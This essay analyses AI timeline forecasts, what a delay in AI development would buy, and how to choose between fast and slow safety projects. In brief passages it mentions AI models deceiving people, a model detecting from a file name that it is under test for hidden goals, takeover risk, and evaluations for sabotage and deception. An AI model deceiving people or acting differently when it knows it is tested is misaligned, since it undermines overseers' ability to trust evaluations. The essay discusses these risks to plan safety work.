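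They also expect people to miss more errors in an AI's work than in a human colleague's. Training rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some will also be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested for hidden goals. Later experiments would expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment they could go unnoticed until a dangerous model is released.

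Chen and colleagues cite this argument and deliberately chose problems with existing benchmarks, where judging success needs little human opinion, so their experiment doesn't contradict it. Infobae reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for the two latest models, while some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with an AI.

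Work that only people can do limits the total gain. If people still have to do a quarter of the work, output per researcher can at most quadruple, however fast AI does the rest. A 5.6-fold gain would require people to do no more than 18% of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same limit in its own research, with computing power as another possible constraint. The limit could rise quickly, and one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. But letting an AI judge safety evidence requires trusting that AI, and the evidence was supposed to establish whether AI can be trusted.

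### Forecasts can change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues describe AI forecasts as inputs to a system that responds to expectations. An early date attracts investment and talent, which may speed up development, but it also makes regulation seem urgent to governments. A late date may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, which began in the 1960s as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that did not keep pace with it would fall behind.

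Acting on an AI forecast could make the forecast, or a verdict based on it, more or less likely to come true. If investors believe AI will arrive in 2028, companies can buy more chips, which makes arrival in 2028 more likely. If safety funders believe the same forecast, they spend sooner, which makes a "not ready" verdict less likely to come true. A "ready" verdict based on a 2057 forecast could also become less likely to come true if funders took it as a reason to wait. Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects. Safety funding is tiny next to what AI companies spend, which suggests that the effect on AI development is larger.

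Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking how the dates would change under different policies and levels of investment. A forecaster who answered that question could show how much of the readiness gap a given policy would close.

### What would a delay buy?

Delaying AI development has become a practical proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law on the most advanced AI, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

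A delay of d days lets capacity grow by a factor of 1.21^(d/365) before the milestone arrives.

| Delay in arrival | Extra safety capacity at 21% growth |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.7% |
| Six weeks | 2.2% |
| 60 days | 3.2% |
| 90 days | 4.8% |
| One year | 21% |
| Two years | 46% |

Measured this way, the proposed wait is worth 3 to 5%, much less than the uncertainty in McAleese's headcount. Even that is probably too high for a single wait, because engineers could keep improving AI with the previous model. Repeated waits would add up. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 90-day waits would take almost a year and a half and be worth 33% in total, while six 14-day waits would be worth 4.5%.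 Häggström considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate.

A delay has more important benefits than growth in headcount. For two weeks, Anthropic's rule keeps a new model out of research on improving future models' capabilities but lets safety researchers use it, so only they benefit from the improvement. A delay also lets a company reassign staff. Amodei said that postponing the training run helped Anthropic put more staff on security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. If safety research grew by 21% in 2025 and 2026, about 180 researchers moving from capabilities work would add as much to the field as another year of ordinary growth.

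Extra time may also be more useful now than it used to be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own much. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show the relevant behavior, and he believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time as operational security, alignment, interpretability and testing. Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* mentions better security around biology labs as a possible benefit outside AI research.

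Researchers at Forethought argue more broadly that later arrival helps. They think resources compound, because money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and early findings help people choose better projects. They estimate the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, at 10 to 25% a year. They also think that a later arrival probably means a slower takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them. Institutions would then see problems coming before they needed solutions, and safety researchers could spend longer working with human-level AI that people still controlled. If so, a year of delay is worth more than 21%. The argument is weaker for a delay imposed by law than for one caused by technical difficulty, because chips could pile up in the meantime and make the takeoff faster.

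The same researchers see drawbacks to waiting. China would probably have more influence over AI that arrived later, and the world would spend more years exposed to dangers such as engineered pandemics before it had advanced AI to help prevent them. A growing movement can also lose its funding or its sense of purpose.

Amodei opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the US lead is large enough to weaken the argument about authoritarian states, and that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that companies can build AI safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Greg Casar, a congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls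 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

A practical objection is that a partial slowdown may have little effect. When the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra models caused concern, the company cut the chips assigned to that family by 59% in a week. But much of that computing power went to its other models, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* (2026). Computing power could likewise shift from one company to another if only some agreed to wait.

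### Which verdicts change?

The next table combines faster hiring with AI assistance to project safety capacity at each arrival date, as a multiple of the 2025 level. Multiples of at least ten are in bold. "Growth responds" means growth of 21% a year until the end of 2026, then 40% a year if AI arrives before 2035 and 15% if it arrives later. The 40% and 15% rates are assumptions, chosen to show a strong response. Dates given only as a year count as the middle of that year.

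| Arrival date | 21% growth | AI doubles output | Growth responds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, the latest date in the November update | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| December 2030, Kokotajlo in January 2026 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | **11** |
| 2032, METR's eight-parameter model | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 | **19** |
| 2034, GATE | 6.1 | **12** | **18** | **37** |
| 2038, Ord | **13** | **26** | 7.3 | **15** |
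| 2042, AI Impacts' 2024 survey | **28** | **56** | **13** | **26** |

Of the verdicts that require tenfold growth, "not ready" in 2027 is the least likely to change, because neither faster hiring nor AI assistance has time to close the gap. At 21% growth a year, getting from 1.8-fold to tenfold would take almost nine more years, far longer than any wait Amodei proposes. If the requirement is only threefold growth, doubling output would be enough to reverse the 2027 verdict.

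The tenfold verdicts for 2030 to 2034 change most easily. All three become "ready" if hiring speeds up and AI doubles output, and either change alone is enough for GATE's. A one-year delay would also change some of these verdicts. For example, it would raise the 2032 figure with AI assistance from 8.4 to just over 10. These reversals assume that AI can do the missing work, such as running evaluations or testing training methods. If the field instead lacks sound judgment about whether a superhuman model is safe, the 21% column is the better guide.

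If AI arrives in 2038, slower growth in safety research changes the verdict from "ready" to "not ready", and AI assistance changes it back. AI would probably more than double researchers' output over so long a period, so "ready" is still the more likely verdict for that requirement. The verdict for 2042 is the same in every column.

Verdicts that depend on the ratio of safety to capabilities research improve much less. If AI doubles the output of both kinds of research, the ratio stays the same. If safety results take longer to check, the ratio falls. To raise it, companies would have to move people and computing power to safety, or keep their newest models out of capabilities work for longer than 14 days.

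## Which decisions about safety work hold under every forecast?

A safety-readiness verdict can change while the decision it informs stays the same. If capacity grows 21% a year, safety work falls short of the tenfold requirement at Kokotajlo's median date but meets it by Ord's. The "ready" verdict depends on funders continuing to pay for that growth, so it gives them no reason to stop. The choice between these forecasts shouldn't affect whether someone hires evaluators this year, but it might affect whether someone starts a doctorate.

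### What is worth doing whenever AI arrives?

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some investments make sense whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method unlike today's. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they include safety research and evaluation capacity. These investments develop people and institutions, so they stay useful if the technology changes.

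Other strategies make sense only for a particular range of dates. Imposing strict safety requirements soon makes sense only if dangerous AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers makes sense only if it is further off. Sarma and colleagues want people who choose such strategies to state the date they are assuming and to reassess as evidence comes in.

They also give arguments for and against planning mainly for early dates. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will have cost money but produced trained people and working evaluation systems. On the other side, money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Hasty regulation can favor large companies over startups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage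 research, and the innovations it prevents can't be counted. Taken to extremes, the argument from catastrophic risk would justify almost any amount of spending.

Most of these costs come from regulation, so they are a weaker objection to funding safety research. A grant to an evaluation group, for example, doesn't burden a startup. The point about unlimited spending still applies to both regulation and research funding. Even if an investment is worthwhile under every forecast, the right amount may depend on the date.

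Whether a decision holds under every forecast also depends on people's goals. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous support for AI research and computing infrastructure regardless of timelines, because research programs and talent take years to develop. Someone who wants more time for safety work could reasonably object, since more computing power might make AI arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues also note that two people with identical forecasts can reach different conclusions if their goals differ.

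Their advice on timing varies by policy. Security measures, which they tie to what AI can do, should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but legislatures need years to set up the programs and so have to start before the losses appear.

One of their suggested triggers for rethinking a long-timeline plan is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. METR's November estimate of AI's time horizon was up to 27 hours, a little over three working days. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027, though only at a 50% success rate. So anyone who adopts this trigger can expect to use it soon. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because AI has already passed several impressive ones without much change in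 policy.

They also concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts. An investment can be worth making in every scenario and still come too late in some of them. They recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

### Robust decision-making and regret

Planners in other fields also have to choose before they know which future they are in. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method that uses computers to test plans rather than to make better predictions. Analysts simulate a plan in a very large number of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They can then change the plan and test it again. The final plan may not be the best for any single future, but it should do acceptably in most of them.

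This approach suits AI timelines because nobody has a good way to weight the different forecasters. If people agreed on the probabilities, they could choose the plan with the highest expected value.

Analysts who use such methods often measure a plan's failures by regret, the difference between what the plan achieves in some future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Ord objects to planning around regret. He says that if transformative AI arrived while a publisher was typesetting his book, he would wish he had done something else, but that the risk of feeling "like a chump" doesn't make writing the book a bad choice. He suspects that this fear puts people off slow projects.

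Minimizing the largest possible regret can go wrong because the rule ignores how likely AI is to arrive early. Suppose a fast project is worth 1 and will certainly finish in time, while a slow project is worth M if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise. Choosing the slow project leads to a regret of 1 if AI arrives early, and choosing the fast one leads to a regret of M − 1 if AI arrives late. The rule therefore favors the slow project whenever M is more than 2, whether the chance of early arrival is 1% or 99%.

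Ord's complaint is slightly different. He criticizes people who imagine only the regret of being too late and forget the regret of having missed something much better. But ignoring the probabilities is a mistake in either case. A reasonable compromise is to calculate expected value separately under each forecast, then look for choices that beat the alternatives under all of them.

### How much value does a slow project lose?

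In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns policymakers against treating uncertainty about dates as permission to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. In the interview he compares the situation to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start on earthworks that could divert the lava, even though they will be useless if the volcano erupts before they are finished.

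Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but he worries that some people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it instead of just insuring against it. He thinks people in AI safety undervalue slow work, such as rising through a government department or founding a research field. AI governance, a term he had to ask Allan Dafoe to explain about ten years ago, is now a field with hundreds of practitioners.

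His main example is a book that takes five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, it keeps about half.

If F is the chance that AI arrives before the slow project finishes, the slow project's expected value is M × (1 − F). It beats the fast one when

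M > 1 / (1 − F)

To be the better choice, the slow project therefore has to be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the fast one under Ord's forecast and at least twice as valuable under Kokotajlo's. A slow project that is three times as valuable is the better choice under both forecasts, but one that is 1.5 times as valuable is better only under Ord's.

Ord thinks slow projects with ten times the impact of the fast alternative are fairly common, and such a project would be much the better choice under both forecasts. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined. But this project succeeded, and most new organizations and books have much less effect. M should be the average over the successes and failures a person could expect when starting out, which may be far below ten.

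The calculation also assumes that a slow project is worthless until it is finished. That is roughly true of a book, but a doctoral student can publish useful papers within a year or two.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He doesn't conclude that everyone should choose slow work.

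### Is work worth more if AI arrives early?

In a reply to Ord that Wiblin reads out in the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt argues that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. Planning is also easier for a world that looks like the present one. And he expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI arrives early.

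The formula can include this advantage. Let L be how many times more a given piece of work is worth if AI arrives within the five years. The slow project then wins when

M > 1 + L × F / (1 − F)

The next table shows how valuable the slow project must be, as a multiple of the fast one. The five years start in the first half of 2026 for the first three forecasts and in December 2026 for the last.

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives within five years | M needed if L = 1 | M needed if L = 3 |
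|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 8% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Ord, early 2026 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | about 50% | 2 | 4 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | at least 35–65% | at least 1.5–2.9 | at least 2.6–6.6 |

The last row uses only the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so the true thresholds are higher. If the deadline is the automated coder, Kokotajlo's August forecast gives the slow project less than a 10% chance of finishing in time, so it has to be more than ten times as valuable even without any extra leverage. Someone who accepts that forecast should start very few five-year projects.

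Ord agrees with most of Greenblatt's points but thinks they apply to some people more than others. Someone who could probably reach a senior AI policy job in government by 2035 may have no equally good way to help next year. Ord also defends Yoshua Bengio's attempt to develop a safer alternative to current AI methods. If governments become willing to delay superintelligence, a credible alternative will make it easier for them to agree, and work on it has to start years earlier.

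An essay in the newsletter Multiplier considers a closer decision, whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. It assumes that the degree would make a person 40% more effective until the end of 2036, but not after. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven years of ordinary work. If the arrival date is spread over a range of years instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

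The essay then replaces the arrival date with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which fall both before and after any particular AI milestone. Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Someone who skips the degree is present for decisions worth 60 points by the end of 2036. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 points but multiplies the remaining 45 by 1.4, for a slightly higher total of 63.

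But if work before 2029 has three times as much leverage, skipping the degree is worth 3 × 15 + 45 = 90 points, while the degree is still worth 63. Any leverage above 1.2 reverses the result. The threefold figure is crudely adapted from answers to a different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the essay concedes that it could be totally wrong. For this decision, a rough guess about leverage matters at least as much as the choice of timeline forecast.

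People who accept the same dates but expect different levels of danger can also disagree about how much extra safety work would help. Suppose the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve as people put more effort into safety. A little extra work then changes that chance in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success without it. The effect is largest when success and failure are about equally likely.

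An optimist might think that AI has a 60% chance of going well if it arrives early and a 95% chance if it arrives late. On those odds, extra work is about five times as useful if AI arrives early (0.24 against 0.05). For a pessimist who puts the chances at 1% and 20%, extra work is about 16 times as useful if AI arrives late (0.16 against 0.01), because early arrival is nearly hopeless whatever anyone does. These multipliers are larger than most of the differences between forecasts in the table.

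Another argument for working on early arrival first is option value. If AI doesn't arrive early, people can switch to slower projects later, whereas someone who prepared only for the 2040s can't recover the lost time if it arrives in 2028. This argument is convincing for work that people can postpone without much loss, but it fails for work that has to happen in sequence. A student has to be trained before supervising others, and some international agreements need earlier, smaller agreements first. More funding in 2035 can't make up for steps that should have happened years before. Young people have a further reason to work on late arrival, since they will probably have much more influence by then.

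### Estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, is the most detailed attempt to compare the value of work at different dates. They consider three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask how much a given effort would achieve in each scenario, leaving aside how likely each one is.

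The value of work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover depends on how much it reduces the risk and on how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if some other disaster would probably follow. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding four other kinds of failure and multiplied them. Each probability assumes people have avoided the failures in the rows above it.

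| What has to go right, assuming no AI takeover | 2027: Taylor / MacAskill | 2035: Taylor / MacAskill | 2045: Taylor / MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
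| People think their values through well and can bargain with one another | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both think the future is most valuable if AI arrives in about 2035. Taylor puts its value 29% above the 2027 scenario and 93% above the 2045 one, while MacAskill puts it 54% and 58% above. They rate 2027 lower mainly because of a greater risk of extreme concentration of power, and 2045 lower mainly because of China's greater influence. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce her 93% to about 75% but wouldn't change the order of the three dates.

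MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, mostly because he thinks few people have good enough values. This hardly affects the comparison between dates, because his pessimism lowers the figures for all three.

A person should therefore focus on 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one. Taylor and MacAskill think this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, because on short timelines the field will lack skilled people more than money. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027, but by 2035 they could build new organizations, and they might also have longer to pay for human-level AI labor. The advice to funders is therefore to aim at dates closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled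 coups, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on dates around 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

Applying this advice still requires a forecast. A funder who could reduce takeover risk equally in both scenarios should focus on 2035 unless early arrival is more than 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives 28% for arrival by January 2029 and 48% for the following eight years, which favors the later scenario. But the highest estimate in the AI Futures Project's November update is a 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Under that estimate, early arrival is almost twice as likely as all later dates combined, so even funders should focus on it unless they could do much more good with extra time.

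Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers and describe several of them as guesses. They initially expected the future to look better on longer timelines, and they say they could have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The difference between the advice for direct workers and the advice for funders is more robust, because it depends mainly on how quickly people and money can be put to use.

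### Sorting the choices

The table applies these tests to some common choices. The times are rough, and a "no" means the choice is worth making under all the forecasts compared here.

| Choice | Time before it helps | Does it depend on the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans for early arrival | Weeks to months | No |
| Evaluations of new models | Weeks to months | No |
| Short research fellowships | Less than a year | No, for people who can start useful work soon afterward |
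| Master's degree in policy | Two years | Yes, and on leverage |
| Doctoral training | About five years | Yes |
| Founding a research subfield | Five to ten years | Yes, unless the expected payoff is very large |
| Building a safety community in China | Many years | Yes, it favors late arrival |
| Investing in today's leading AI companies | Varies | Yes, it favors early arrival |

Emergency plans are useful mainly if AI arrives soon, but they are worth making under every forecast because they take few resources, so little is lost if it doesn't. Forethought gives the example of working out in detail how to reduce risk with techniques that are ready to use now. Such plans go out of date as models and governments change, so somebody has to keep revising them.

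Evaluations are worth doing under every forecast because every new model needs testing, whether it is the last before transformative AI or twenty more will follow, and a team that tests this year's model will be better at testing the next. The forecast can still affect which evaluations come first. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should start with tests for sabotage and deception by AI that does research.

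A fellowship of a few months gives some benefit under almost any forecast, because its graduates can start work within the year and keep working for decades if AI arrives late. Training beginners may produce little benefit by the end of 2027, because the field is short of senior people to supervise them. If AI arrives early, a fellowship that retrains experienced engineers helps more than one that introduces undergraduates to the subject. Forethought considers outreach to high school students much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027.

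A doctorate has to meet the same thresholds as other five-year projects. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, it must be at least twice as valuable as the alternative, or four times as valuable with threefold leverage. Some doctorates will meet these thresholds, particularly if the student can do useful safety research from the first year. The risk depends on the time remaining, so a student one year from finishing faces much less of it than someone about to apply, and should usually finish.

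A subfield that takes ten years to mature must be more valuable than faster work to be worth starting, because AI may arrive first. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast puts the chance of that at about 73%, so the subfield must be 3.7 times as valuable, or about nine times if work counts three times as much when AI arrives within those ten years. Ord's forecast puts the chance at about 40%, which lowers the requirements to 1.7 times and three times. A new subfield as valuable as AI governance might be worth starting under either forecast, but an ordinary new research agenda would not be.

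The founders should also allow for a very different world. Forethought's essay on broad timelines points out that by 2035 other companies might lead AI development, China might have its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. Ord would therefore put less weight on projects designed around today's companies and politicians.

One person's best choice may depend on the forecast, but a whole field can include that choice in a plan that holds under every forecast. A student has to choose between a doctorate and a job, but a funder can support some people on each path, so that somebody is prepared whenever AI arrives. Each person can then specialize in the work they are best placed to do.

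People with slow projects also have to decide how often to reconsider them. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video in early 2026 about why many experts' timelines had grown longer. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. Someone who started a doctorate because of the first shift and left because of the second would have disrupted their work twice and finished neither the doctorate nor their earlier project. It is better to set a threshold at the start, such as how likely advanced AI would have to be to arrive before the project is done for it to stop being worth finishing, and to leave only when forecasts pass that threshold by a clear margin.
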